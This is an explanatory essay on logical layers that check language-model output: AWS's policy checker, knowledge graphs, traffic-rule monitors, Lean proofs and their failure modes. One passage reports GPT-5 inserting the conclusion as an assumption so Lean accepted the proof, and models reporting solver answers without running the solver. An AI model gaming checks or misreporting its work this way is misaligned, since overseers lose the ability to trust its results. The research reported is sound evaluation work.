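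Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has a product called Automated Reasoning checks. A company uploads a document, such as its returns policy or staff handbook. A language model translates the document passage by passage into variables and rules, and a program merges the results. The company's staff can then read the rules in structured English, correct them, and run test questions with known answers.

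Each variable has a written description. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, these descriptions affect translation accuracy more than anything else. For example, an employee may say she has worked somewhere for two years, while the parental leave rule counts months, so the description should explain that two years means 24 months. Someone has to anticipate such phrasings, much as a knowledge engineer would, but on a smaller scale.

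When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (what the chatbot claimed). A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, compares the translations. By default, the service reports the text as ambiguous unless all three have the same meaning. If they do, the solver tests the conclusion against the rules.

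### One refund rule from sentence to verdict

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the service they built at AWS and try it on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. One sentence of the policy denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. The language model turned it into this formula:

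`(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)) (not isRefundEligible))`

The symbol `=>` means "implies" and comes before the two statements it connects, so the formula means that if the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, no refund is due. The model wrote another rule from a later part of the document: if the airline denied the passenger boarding, a refund is due.

A customer explains that his flight left without him because the airline denied him boarding, and asks whether he can have a refund. The chatbot replies that he can. The translation has three premises (the flight operated, he did not travel, the airline denied him boarding) and one conclusion (a refund is due). The solver first tests whether the premises can be true together with the rules. They can't, because a refund is due under one rule and not due under the other. The service returns "Impossible" and lists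 the two rules.

The chatbot's answer was right, but the rules were wrong because the model had not recognised the later passage as an exception to the earlier one. A specific case exposed the error, as with MYCIN's missing rules. One repair is to make the first rule apply only if the airline did not deny boarding. The verdicts are then as follows.

| The customer's facts | The chatbot's answer | Verdict |
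|---|---|---|
| Flight operated, did not travel, denied boarding | A refund is due | Valid |
| Flight operated, did not travel, denied boarding | No refund is due | Invalid |
| Flight operated, did not travel, no reason given | No refund is due | Satisfiable |

The result is "Valid" if the solver searches for a situation in which the rules and premises are true but the conclusion is false, and finds none. It is "Satisfiable" if the solver finds one situation in which the answer is right and another in which it is wrong. The service returns both situations, so the chatbot can add the missing condition or ask the customer why he didn't travel. With the unrepaired rules, the third answer would have been "Valid", although it is wrong for anyone who was denied boarding and forgot to mention it.

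The solver is most useful when several rules interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar, but then the discount is at most 25 per cent. A 10 per cent tax applies to whatever they spend.

A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season. Without credits, she pays $37.50 less 40 per cent, plus $10, plus tax, which comes to $35.75, and the chatbot tells her that she can't afford it. With credits, the price before tax rises to about $38.13, but she can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9. Her total is then about $32.13, or $35.34 with tax, which she can afford. Two language models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer, while the solver found the counterexample. Newer models may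 well answer this correctly, but the solver's method does not depend on noticing that credits lower the total.

### What a "Valid" verdict covers

The solver's verdict is correct if the translation is, but AWS acknowledges that language models do the translation and may make errors. The verdict also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims that he can hand in his homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service might find the claim valid.

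MYCIN gave bad cholera advice for the same reason. It had no way to represent the patient's death. But Amazon's service will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the phrases it could not translate, which gives the chatbot's owner a warning that MYCIN's users never had. The service does not block anything itself, so the owner's software has to act on the warning.

AWS also recommends that each policy cover a single field, such as parental leave or product returns. The rule-based systems that lasted were similarly narrow.

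### What the 99 per cent measures

AWS's launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not explain its headline figure. An and colleagues explain how they arrived at a similar one. They used 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies, of which 377 had correct answers. Most of the other 186 had answers that the researchers had made incorrect, for example by removing a condition or reversing the claim. The service judged each pair three times, making 1,689 decisions, using rules that no person had corrected.

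Their main measure, which they call soundness, is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. The service made 1,689 decisions and wrongly approved ten answers, so its soundness was 99.4 per cent. It approved 179 answers in total, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. It also approved only 15 per cent of the correct answers. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42 per cent.

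| Method | Wrong approvals (out of 558 chances) | Correct answers approved (out of 1,131) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares a model's repeated answers | 118 | 976 | 93.0% |
| LINC, an earlier system with a logic prover | 1 | 75 | 99.9% |

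A method that approved nothing would score 100 per cent for soundness, so An and colleagues also report how many correct answers each method approved. The language-model judges used no formal logic; each read the policy and the answer and gave an opinion. About one in 13 of their joint approvals was wrong. Amazon's approvals were therefore somewhat more reliable than the judges', but much of its lead in soundness comes from approving half as many answers. That caution is more practical for a bank that can pass doubtful answers to its staff than for a shop that uses a chatbot in place of staff.

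The spoiled answers may also differ from the mistakes that chatbots really make, as An and colleagues acknowledge.

A person spent several hours correcting the rules for the Ryanair policy by hand, using the service's feedback. On 62 test cases, wrong approvals then fell from two to none, and the service approved 20 of the 44 correct answers instead of 11. Only 18 of the answers were incorrect, so a true error rate of 15 per cent could still have produced no wrong approvals. About a third of the tests were not used in the revision.

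Part of the person's work was interpreting the policy. It offers refunds for delays of five hours or more but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who travelled anyway qualifies. Neither a language model nor a solver can decide that for Ryanair.

A chatbot can also use the service's findings to rewrite its answers. On policies from real businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of answers that the service rated valid from 9 to 46 per cent. Answers rated "Impossible" never became valid, probably because the fault was in the rules.

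Some systems contain formal rules but don't use them to check anything. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) used Amazon's service to turn accounting standards into formal rules, then put the rules into a language model's instructions. The system answered 94.7 per cent of a set of financial questions correctly, 4.3 percentage points more than without the rules. No solver tested the answers, so the rules could influence them but couldn't guarantee that they complied with the standards.

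### Ontologies and knowledge graphs

Besides the kinds of things in a field, an ontology can list the relations between them. A knowledge graph is a network of facts that uses such a list, with each fact linking two things. In an invented example, a shop's graph might contain these facts and one rule:

- Order 17 contains the H2.
- The H2 is an in-ear headphone.
- Every in-ear headphone is a hygiene product.
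- IF an order contains a hygiene product and the customer has opened it, THEN the customer cannot return it.

A customer who has opened order 17 asks to return it. A language model turns her question into a query, and a reasoning program follows the links in the graph from the order to the H2, then to in-ear headphones, then to hygiene products. The program returns "no" with the chain of facts, and the language model phrases the reply. Here the graph supplies the answer, but the shop could also use it to constrain answers, such as by blocking any reply that names a product missing from the catalogue.

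RDFox, a program for reasoning over such graphs, is widely used. Its maker, Oxford Semantic Technologies, claims that it runs on tens of millions of Samsung phones. Computer scientists from the University of Oxford founded the company, and Samsung bought it in 2024. RDFox works out the consequences of its rules in advance, a form of forward chaining, and updates those consequences when the facts change. On a phone, most of the changing facts presumably come from the owner's own data, while the rules can be the same for every owner. Each phone should therefore need very little upkeep, but the company has not published figures that would confirm this.

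The upkeep is easier to see in medicine. Hospitals in many countries record diagnoses and procedures with SNOMED CT, an ontology of more than 350,000 clinical concepts. Its editors define many of them in a description logic, the kind of language that AT&T used for PROSE, so a program can work out that viral pneumonia is both a lung disease and an infection. An international organisation funded by member countries maintains SNOMED CT and publishes a new release every month. Each hospital then has to update whatever depends on the terms that changed. In Boston, a similar change, to the internal code for a drug, stopped the amiodarone alert from working.

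A reasoner over a graph guarantees that its result follows from the stored facts and definitions. The facts may still be wrong or missing, and programs treat missing facts differently. Suppose nobody has entered the H2 as an in-ear headphone. A program that treats its data as complete will infer that the customer can return it, while one that allows for missing facts will output "unknown". The second approach is safer but gives the shop fewer answers.

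The language model may also misstate a correct result, so Mättas and colleagues distinguish "grounded" from "guaranteed". A chatbot that looks up facts and cites them is grounded, but its final sentence is guaranteed to match those facts only if a program checks it.

### Traffic law as a rule set for cars

Amazon's service takes 5 to 15 seconds to check an answer, which is far too slow for a car. A system that acts needs a faster program to compare each planned action with the rules and permit, repair or reject it. For example, a car's driving system might plan to overtake a delivery van that is blocking the lane. The program permits the plan if the line in the middle of the road is broken and no one is coming. If the line is solid, the program rejects the plan or, if it can repair plans, might substitute the nearest legal one, which is to wait behind the van.

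The German car-parts supplier HELLA, which trades as FORVIA HELLA, has worked on rules of this kind for several years. HELLA (2024) announced a "Traffic Rule Engine" that it was developing with the testing company TÜV Rheinland. According to HELLA, the software uses sensor and map data to compare the car's planned actions with local traffic regulations, and alerts the driving system to any deviation. It is meant for cars that can drive themselves at least part of the time, with the manufacturer rather than the driver responsible while they do. HELLA (2025) added that the rules were specific to each country and covered case law as well as statutes.

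In May 2026, Ignite, HELLA's software venture, announced that it was working with Oxford Semantic Technologies on a version that uses RDFox. Felix Kortmann, Ignite's chief technology officer, claims that translating traffic laws into machine-readable rules will give manufacturers "deterministic evidence" for regulators. That is, the same situation would always produce the same verdict, with a record of the rules behind it. *Unlocking automated driving level 3 & 4 through explainable compliance* (Kortmann, 2026), a talk announced for November, describes rules that a computer evaluates as the car drives, with "proof trees" that trace each verdict.

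All of this comes from the companies. Their announcement in May gave no test results and named no car on the road that used the software. Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* (2026) calls the software simulation-based, while Tarre (2026), in *Ignite & Oxford launch AI tool for AV safety compliance*, reports that it will check behaviour both in simulation and in operation. In HELLA's 2024 description, the engine sends feedback to the driving system but does not override it. The published accounts therefore describe a monitor, and whether a car responds to it depends on how the manufacturer builds the car.

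Such a monitor could guarantee at most that an action fits the formal rules, and only if the sensors have described the situation correctly. Tarre mentions recalls in the United States after self-driving cars drove into flooded roads. A rule set could keep a car off a flooded road only if the car recognised the water and a rule covered it.

Kortmann (2026), in *Explainable Compliance in AD*, lists legal interpretation, conflicting constraints and differences between countries among the difficulties of the legal work. For example, many traffic laws require a speed suited to the conditions, and an engineer can't turn that into a formula without choosing a number. XCON also had conflicting rules, and its engine gave priority to the more specific one. Ignite claims that its approach needs less manual coding for each country. HELLA can send new rules to cars over the air, which delivers corrections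 quickly, but somebody still has to notice that a law has changed and rewrite the rule.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write mathematical theorems and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from a few fixed axioms and rules of inference. Other parts of Lean help to find proofs and may contain bugs, but the kernel checks the proofs they produce.

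Suppose a model has to prove in Lean that if "A and B" is true, then "B and A" is true. A proof of "A and B" is a pair consisting of a proof of A and a proof of B. The model can write a program that takes this pair and swaps the two proofs. The kernel checks that the first now proves B and the second proves A, and accepts the program. If the program returned the pair unchanged, the kernel would reject it because the first item would prove A instead of B.

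Lean reports where a rejected proof went wrong, and the model can try again. A model that fails 999 times and succeeds once has still proved the theorem. The failed attempts take time but do not make the result less certain.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is an example of the combination. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, including the hardest one, which only five contestants solved. People first translated the problems into Lean, and DeepMind reported that AlphaProof then took from minutes to three days to solve them. Anyone who accepts the Lean statements as faithful translations can rely on the proofs without reading every step.

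The dates also suggest that Lean was used to check the proof, not to find it. A sceptic such as Richard Sutton could reasonably credit the discovery to learning alone. The check gave people reason to trust the proof, which is what a knowledge layer is supposed to add.

Lean's kernel seldom has to change, because the rules of logic don't depend on products, laws or seasons. Mathematicians constantly add new ideas, but they define them using the existing axioms, and a new definition can't make an old theorem false. But a new rule in a company's policy can contradict the old ones, as the shop's rule against refunds on sale items did.

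Amazon's solver is also a general program that can stay the same for years, but people have to keep revising the airline's refund rules it works on.

Proof checking still needs some upkeep. Volunteers maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of Lean definitions and theorems. When they reorganise it, older proofs may stop working with the new version. But Lean then rejects the proof and shows where it failed, whereas the amiodarone alert failed silently.

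A checked proof may also rest on a condition that Lean cannot check. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) designed a method at AWS for choosing among several possible translations of a rule. They proved in Lean that the method is safe if a language model makes no false judgements about what the original sentence implies. Lean cannot check those judgements, and when they tried the method on 152 statements, they found at least three chosen translations that were too weak to enforce what the sentence meant.

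### The proponents' case

Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City St George's, University of London, has argued for combining logic with neural networks for more than 20 years. In the chapter he wrote with Tran and Mota, he divides the history of AI into waves. The first, in the 1980s, relied on stored knowledge and was "well-founded and inefficient". The second, from the 2010s, learned from data and was efficient but unsound. He expects the third to be neurosymbolic.

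Tran and colleagues complain that companies correct their models' mistakes case by case through further training, at great expense and without ever finishing. Critics of expert systems made almost the same complaint about adding rules. Their alternative is a cycle:

1. Extract explicit rules from a network as it learns.
2. Reason formally about those rules.
3. Put the corrected knowledge back into the network, which can then be smaller.

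They believe this would let users question a system and intervene in it, and would replace benchmark scores with guarantees. In their own tests, a small network built this way learned better than competing methods on five of seven data sets.

Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author on the proposal to join Cyc to a language model, focuses on a different weakness, the lack of robustness. He argued in a 2020 essay that larger networks and more data would not produce robust AI. He called for a hybrid that keeps large-scale learning but adds explicit knowledge, reasoning and internal models of the world that a program can update as events unfold. Marcus wants symbols mainly to represent what is true, while d'Avila Garcez wants them mainly to make reasoning provable.

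Companies make a more practical case. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning* (All Things Distributed, 2026), Cook, an Amazon scientist who co-wrote the paper on its policy checker, describes filtering out a model's false statements after it produces them. He cites start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math, along with Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, as evidence that the approach is spreading. Amazon sells such a filter, so he has an interest in the argument, but the number of laboratories that use proof checkers supports him.

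Tran and colleagues cited a 2024 OpenAI model's failures at multiplication and formal reasoning as evidence for logical layers. But in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's Olympiad problems, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker. It is now hard to argue that neural networks need a logical layer to reason well. The argument about trust remains stronger, because a fluent wrong proof can look much like a correct one.

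It is less clear how far the success of proof checkers carries over to companies. A theorem is already a precise statement, and once mathematicians have agreed on its formal version, nothing outside Lean can make the proof wrong. But a company's system must translate each passenger's account of a missed flight into variables that somebody chose in advance. The three designs that deal with customers, patients or roads all depend on this kind of translation. None of them so far implements d'Avila Garcez's full cycle, in which the network's own knowledge becomes rules that are fed back into the network.

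## Where current logical layers fail

A refund checker can fail on a customer's message in four ways. A language model translates the policy and then the message into formulas, and it can get either translation wrong. The symbols in the formulas may not stand for what their names suggest. The rules may not express what the shop meant, or they may not cover the case. Researchers tested all four kinds of failure in 2025 and 2026, but they measured translation most thoroughly.

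### From sentence to formula

A parser or solver rejects a formula with a missing bracket but accepts a grammatical one with the wrong meaning. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) notes that standard parsers and theorem provers cannot automatically detect such errors in meaning.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how this can happen with three Lean versions of a theorem from calculus. The theorem is that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum in the set.

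- The faithful version states that at some point in the set the function is at least as large as at every other point.
- Another version omits the condition that the set contains any points, which makes the statement false for an empty set.
- A version with two phrases in the wrong order states that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, because one can choose the same point.

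Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. Nobody can prove the one that fails for an empty set, so someone would probably notice that error. The version with the swapped phrases has a very short proof, and Lean would certify it.

Getting the grammar right has long been easier than getting the meaning right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites older tests in which language models wrote planning problems in the formal language PDDL. More than 96 per cent of the output was grammatical, but only 25 to 34 per cent had the right meaning. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) found a similar pattern when three small open models translated long English sentences into logic. Of 3,000 formulas, 1,288 were malformed and 692 matched the reference translation. The other 1,020 were well formed but had a different meaning, so a parser would have accepted them. On simpler sentences, 66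 to 74 per cent of the formulas matched.

Larger models do better, though it is hard to say by how much without a person checking each formula. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, devised a test that needs no reference translation and ran it on 227 rules from Texas law, about traffic, hunting and fishing:

1. A model translates the rule into a formula.
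2. The model describes that formula in English, without seeing the original rule.
3. The model translates its description into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the formulas matched for 45 per cent of the traffic rules and 62 per cent of the wildlife rules. With GPT-5.2, they matched for 61 and 67 per cent. When a model also looked for the faulty step and redid it, up to three times, between 79 and 86 per cent matched.

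These figures make the first translation look worse than it was, because the mistake could have happened at any of the three steps. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing the solver's verdicts. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed the test were faithful, but so were eight of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had one detail wrong, such as a limit or a qualifier. That is a good result for a difficult text, though the sample is tiny. Even one wrong limit can change who gets a refund under a refund policy.

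A formula can pass the test without being faithful to the original rule. If the model drops a condition in the first translation, the English description and the second formula will lack it too, so the two formulas will match. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare each description with the original rule and found signs of a changed meaning in about 16 per cent of the rules that passed.

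Some of the rules that were hard to repair contained exceptions, nested conditions joined by "and" and "or", or limits that depended on another value. Others needed a concept missing from the formal vocabulary of close to 200 terms. The models also translated each rule by itself, although statutes often refer to one another. An exception in a later passage had also caused the mistake in Ryanair's refund rules.

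Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems to translate into Lean and prove. When the models did both in one pass, Lean accepted 87 to 99 per cent of their output. One problem's conclusion concerned "a design by Max", which DeepSeek-R1 translated as a design that Max adores. The proof was valid, and a second language model judging the translations missed the error.

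Mistranslation is partly an old problem, since knowledge engineers also had to turn experts' sentences into rules. But when a logical layer accepts free text, every message can introduce a new translation error.

### What the symbols stand for

In some designs, a neural network also learns the symbols. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that learns to drive from pictures labelled only with the correct action. The model has a rule that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, but it can satisfy this rule perfectly while representing pedestrians as red lights.

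| In the picture | Intended symbol | Symbol the model may learn | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | red light | red light | stop |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Neither | none | none | go |

Training compares only the action with the correct answer, and both sets of symbols produce the same actions, so training does not favor the intended set. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that this holds even if the rule is correct, the labels contain no mistakes, and the pictures cover every combination of lights and pedestrians. The name "pedestrian" helps people read the rule, but the calculation would be the same with any other name. Lenat said much the same about expert systems in 1985.

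Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, in which the model satisfies the rules but gives the symbols a meaning nobody intended. It is harmless while the car only has to stop in the right places, but dangerous when engineers use the symbols for something else. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the model in an ambulance, with a new rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency. It would then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Its explanations would also be wrong, since it would report a red light whenever it stopped for a person.

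Marra and colleagues give a simpler case with handwritten digits. A network receives three images, and the only rule is that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can always satisfy this rule by reading every image as zero, because 0 + 0 = 0.

Telling the network the correct totals rules out this trick but not all others. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the training data consist of two pairs of images, a 4 and a 5 with the total 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the total 5. A network that reads the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4 gets both totals right. Adding a pair of 4s with the total 8 would correct part of this, because a network that reads every 4 the same way would have to read it as 4. So whether the rules determine the symbols' meanings depends on the examples as well as the rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*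 (2026) traces the problem to symmetries, meaning ways of exchanging symbols that leave every rule satisfied.

Shortcuts are common in experiments. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained four kinds of neurosymbolic model on pairs of digits labelled with their sums. The models identified only 3 to 13 per cent of the digits correctly, about the same as guessing. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one image of each digit and had the models compare new images with the labelled ones, accuracy rose to between 95 and 98 per cent. The remedy helped much less with real driving pictures. Labelling 126 of them raised the best model's score for recognising the reasons behind each action from 0.08 to 0.16, where 1 is perfect.

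Shortcuts are a new kind of failure. In MYCIN, a physician decided whether an organism was rod-shaped, so the symbol meant what physicians meant by it. The problem occurs only in designs whose networks learn symbols from final answers alone. Amazon's policy checker has a written description of each variable, and a car's camera software is far less free to confuse pedestrians with lights if it was trained on pictures with the pedestrians marked. Still, testing only the car's actions will not reveal a shortcut. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) warns that the published method for counting shortcuts can give a wrong and unstable number on a realistic benchmark.

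### A valid proof about the wrong rule

Even when the translation is right and the symbols mean what they should, a rule may differ from what its writers intended. This difference is called the specification gap. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives an example from programming. A programmer who wants to check a method that inserts an item into a list writes that after an insertion at a valid position, the item at that position should be the new one.

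A list of three items has four valid positions for an insertion, numbered 0 to 3, because the new item can go at the end. One plausible formal specification covers only positions less than the length of the list, which are 0 to 2. A program that loses every item added at the end would still pass this check.

Access rules can go wrong in a similar way. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes tests with deliberately faulty permissions. In one, the written policy lets a user see a patient's identification number, but the formal rule grants access to the whole patient record. The rule is well formed, and a program will enforce it without error.

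Rules can also go out of date. If the shop extends its refund period and nobody edits the 30-day rule, the checker will keep proving that customers are due nothing after 30 days. The studies of translation compare a formula with a fixed text, so they can't show how often this happens. Marra and colleagues write that a symbolic check provides guarantees "relative to a formal specification".

The same failure occurred with XCON, which produced correct diagrams that Digital's plants couldn't use. Proof also adds a risk, because staff who might have questioned a program's advice may be slower to question something that a computer has proved.

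The new tools can also narrow the gap. Liu and colleagues built a system that writes several formal versions of a programmer's sentence, translates each back into English and compares it with the original. It also runs the code to see which versions hold. If two plausible versions remain, the system shows the programmer a specific case where they differ. This raised the share of returned formulas that were correct from 75 to 92 per cent on one set of tasks and from 64 to 85 per cent on another. The model was fairly small, and a program that knew the right answers stood in for the programmer, so real users would probably do somewhat worse.

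The specialists who corrected MYCIN and the pathologists who wrote ripple-down rules also worked from specific cases. They had to wait for a case to go wrong, whereas a program can now generate such a case on request. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites an older test in which asking the user to resolve ambiguities raised the accuracy of translation into temporal logic from 44 to 86 per cent.

The gap is widest when the model that has to pass the check can also change the rules. Kim and colleagues had a model first write the assumptions, then prove the conclusion without altering them. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added an assumption during the second stage. Of the 105 additions the researchers classified, 59 were the conclusion itself. Lean accepts such a proof because it checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its assumptions, but it sometimes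 mistranslated the problem in the first stage, which is harder to detect.

The models did not usually do this. The researchers found no evidence that models working in a single pass systematically distorted the translation to get a proof. The additions were also easy to find by comparing the two stages. A company can prevent them by storing its rules where the chatbot cannot edit them.

### When no rule settles the case

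When MYCIN lacked a relevant rule, it carried on without one. A solver can instead report that the rules are compatible with both answers. The layer can then let the chatbot's answer through, block it, or pass the case to a person. The layer's usefulness depends heavily on how often the rules leave the answer undecided, so a test that reports only accuracy omits an important part of the result.

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Five language models had to decide whether a clause established a statement, contradicted it or left it open. Each model first answered directly, then translated the clause and the statement into logic for a solver to decide. The table gives two kinds of mistake as percentages of all examples. An "unsupported yes" treats an open statement as established, and a "missed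 yes" treats an established statement as open.

| Model | Unsupported yes, model alone | Unsupported yes, with solver | Missed yes, model alone | Missed yes, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 27.3 |

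The solver cut unsupported answers by at least half for every model, but it also left open more questions that the clause had settled. Overall accuracy rose from 63 to 75 per cent with Claude, but fell to 45 per cent with DeepSeek and 42 per cent with Llama, both below the 48 per cent that a program would score by always answering "open". The solver's value therefore depended mostly on how well the model translated.

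Some questions stay open even after a perfect translation into logic. One clause, for example, covers all information disclosed, regardless of the way or form. Most readers would conclude that this includes speech, but that does not follow in strict logic unless somebody has added the rule that speaking is a way of disclosing. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, 71 statements that earlier annotators had considered established became open. This is the qualification problem again, except that the user now gets an "open" verdict instead of bad advice.

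Wang and colleagues also asked the models to run the solver themselves and report its answer. Claude's accuracy rose to 83 per cent, but the models often answered without running the solver, and its actual result contradicted their answers. Such an answer may well be right, but it is not guaranteed to be, so the company's software has to run the solver.

Kim and colleagues found similar caution. In one of their two problem sets, the models answered "uncertain" 27 per cent of the time, even though every question had a definite answer. In both sets, 94 to 98 per cent of the models' definite answers were correct. Amazon's checker was stricter still, approving only 15 per cent of correct answers.

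The clearest figures on coverage come from Clark and Katz. Their program checks a language model's formula against a large English grammar, hand-written by linguists, that lists the possible meanings of a sentence. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book. The program certifies the formula if a solver finds it equivalent to one of these meanings, and withholds a verdict if the grammar can't handle the sentence.

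Clark and Katz then used the certified formulas to answer questions from three standard sets of logic puzzles. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of right, wrong and unanswered questions per 1,000, in that order.

| Which formulas the software uses | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first that runs, with no check | 765 / 133 / 102 | 853 / 112 / 35 | 511 / 7 / 482 |
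| Certified if possible, otherwise unchecked | 790 / 108 / 102 | 928 / 38 / 34 | 874 / 0 / 126 |
| Certified only | 255 / 0 / 745 | 702 / 0 / 298 | 567 / 0 / 433 |

When it used only certified formulas, the system made no mistakes but left between 30 and 75 per cent of the questions unanswered, because a single uncertified sentence blocks the whole question. If each question depended on ten sentences, and each sentence had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing, only about 35 per cent of questions would get through. A company with long policies would have the same problem.

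Checks that only filter can't fix this. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a benchmark of six ways to make a language model's output more reliable. Having several runs vote or the model correct itself only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. The article recommends replacing generated text with fixed lookups where possible, and tracking accuracy alongside yield, the share of all records that come out usable.

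A check that describes the fault can recover slightly more of the rejected formulas. Clark and Katz took 500 rejected formulas and gave the model up to three more attempts at each. It fixed 5 per cent when told only to try again, 23 per cent when given a short description of the fault, and 63 per cent when shown the grammar's own formulas. The last figure is less impressive because the model had a correct answer to copy.

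The new designs can therefore report gaps that an expert system would have missed, but only for facts represented by a variable, so the shop's checker would still miss the slow courier. None of these tests measures how often such misses occur, because the formal language could express every question in them.

### The case for a partial check

Defenders of logical layers can accept all of this and still argue that a partial check with known limits is better than none. Clark and Katz's results support them. On ProofWriter, using certified formulas where possible and unchecked ones otherwise gave 25 more right answers and 25 fewer wrong ones per 1,000 questions than using no check, and left no more questions unanswered. The gains were larger on the other two sets. A company could therefore add such a check without sending more cases to its staff.

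The contract study also supports this, since the solver reduced unsupported answers with all five models. The usual alternative, a second language model that judges the first, did poorly in Clark and Katz's hardest test. The best judge accepted 99 per cent of the correct formulas but rejected only half of the wrong ones, while their program classified all 2,000 formulas correctly. The judges were small models, and a larger one would probably have caught more errors.

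The weak part of the reply is "known limits". The sentences in these puzzles are simple or artificial, and Clark and Katz wrote the hardest set themselves. They also had to prepare a profile for each set, telling the program how that set names things, and they adjusted these profiles on benchmark cases. Wang and colleagues contrast a typical test sentence, which says that regular coffee drinkers are dependent on caffeine, with a contract clause that forbids three acts unless the other party approves in writing. An error rate of zero on the first kind of text is weak evidence about the second. A company would know its layer's limits only after testing the layer on its own documents and customers, and would have to test again whenever the policy or the language model changed.

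Staff can also stop paying attention. If a checker sends three-quarters of its cases to reviewers, they could start dismissing its flags, much as doctors often override drug safety alerts. A fair test would compare the layer plus tired reviewers with no layer at all, and none of these studies did that. There is good evidence that partial checks remove wrong answers, but much less on whether people handle the remaining cases well.

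## Language models as writers of rules and as substitutes for them

Expert systems were expensive mainly because people had to write the rules and then keep changing them. Language models might avoid this cost by writing the rules from a company's documents, or by following the documents directly, without formal rules. If either approach worked reliably, the history of expert systems would be a poor guide to the new designs.

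### Turning documents into rules

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that language models can now overcome the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. King was one of the builders of Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to test them. He thinks expert systems had a great advantage over language models. If their facts and rules were correct, they did not hallucinate, because every conclusion followed by explicit steps. Their weakness was that people had to extract the knowledge by hand. But most explicit human knowledge is in written text, and language models can translate that text into formal statements on a scale that was impossible before. A new generation of expert systems could therefore build and update its knowledge bases automatically. In outline, King proposes this procedure:

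1. A language model finds the claims, quantities and conditions in a set of documents.
2. It translates them into formal statements that use the terms of an established ontology.
3. Other programs check the grammar of the statements and whether they contradict each other.
4. The system links each statement to the evidence for it.
5. People or experiments settle whatever remains uncertain.

King accepts that models still make mistakes, especially with complex tables, figures and conditions that a text only implies.

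The argument is strong for knowledge that is already written down. A model that read each new product manual and drafted rule changes would have made XCON easier to maintain. A model could also draft updates to a program that applies tax or benefits law whenever a legislature amends that law.

The third step is the weak point because a consistency check catches contradictions but passes a false statement that agrees with all the others. King's robots can test a doubtful claim about yeast by experiment, but no experiment can show whether a shop meant its 30 days to run from purchase or from delivery, so somebody at the shop has to decide.

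### An engine is easier to check than a rule

Hochstenbach, De Roo and colleagues built Eyeling, an inference engine, largely with language models. It runs rules written in Notation3, a language for writing rules about data on the web. Their paper *Building Thoroughly Tested Semantic Rule Engines in the Age of GenAI* (2026) presents more than 1,000 tests of whether an engine follows Notation3's published specification. Eyeling passes all of them, while three older engines each fail at least one.

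The tests were developed alongside Eyeling, so they may suit it better than its rivals, but anyone who doubts a result can check it against the specification.

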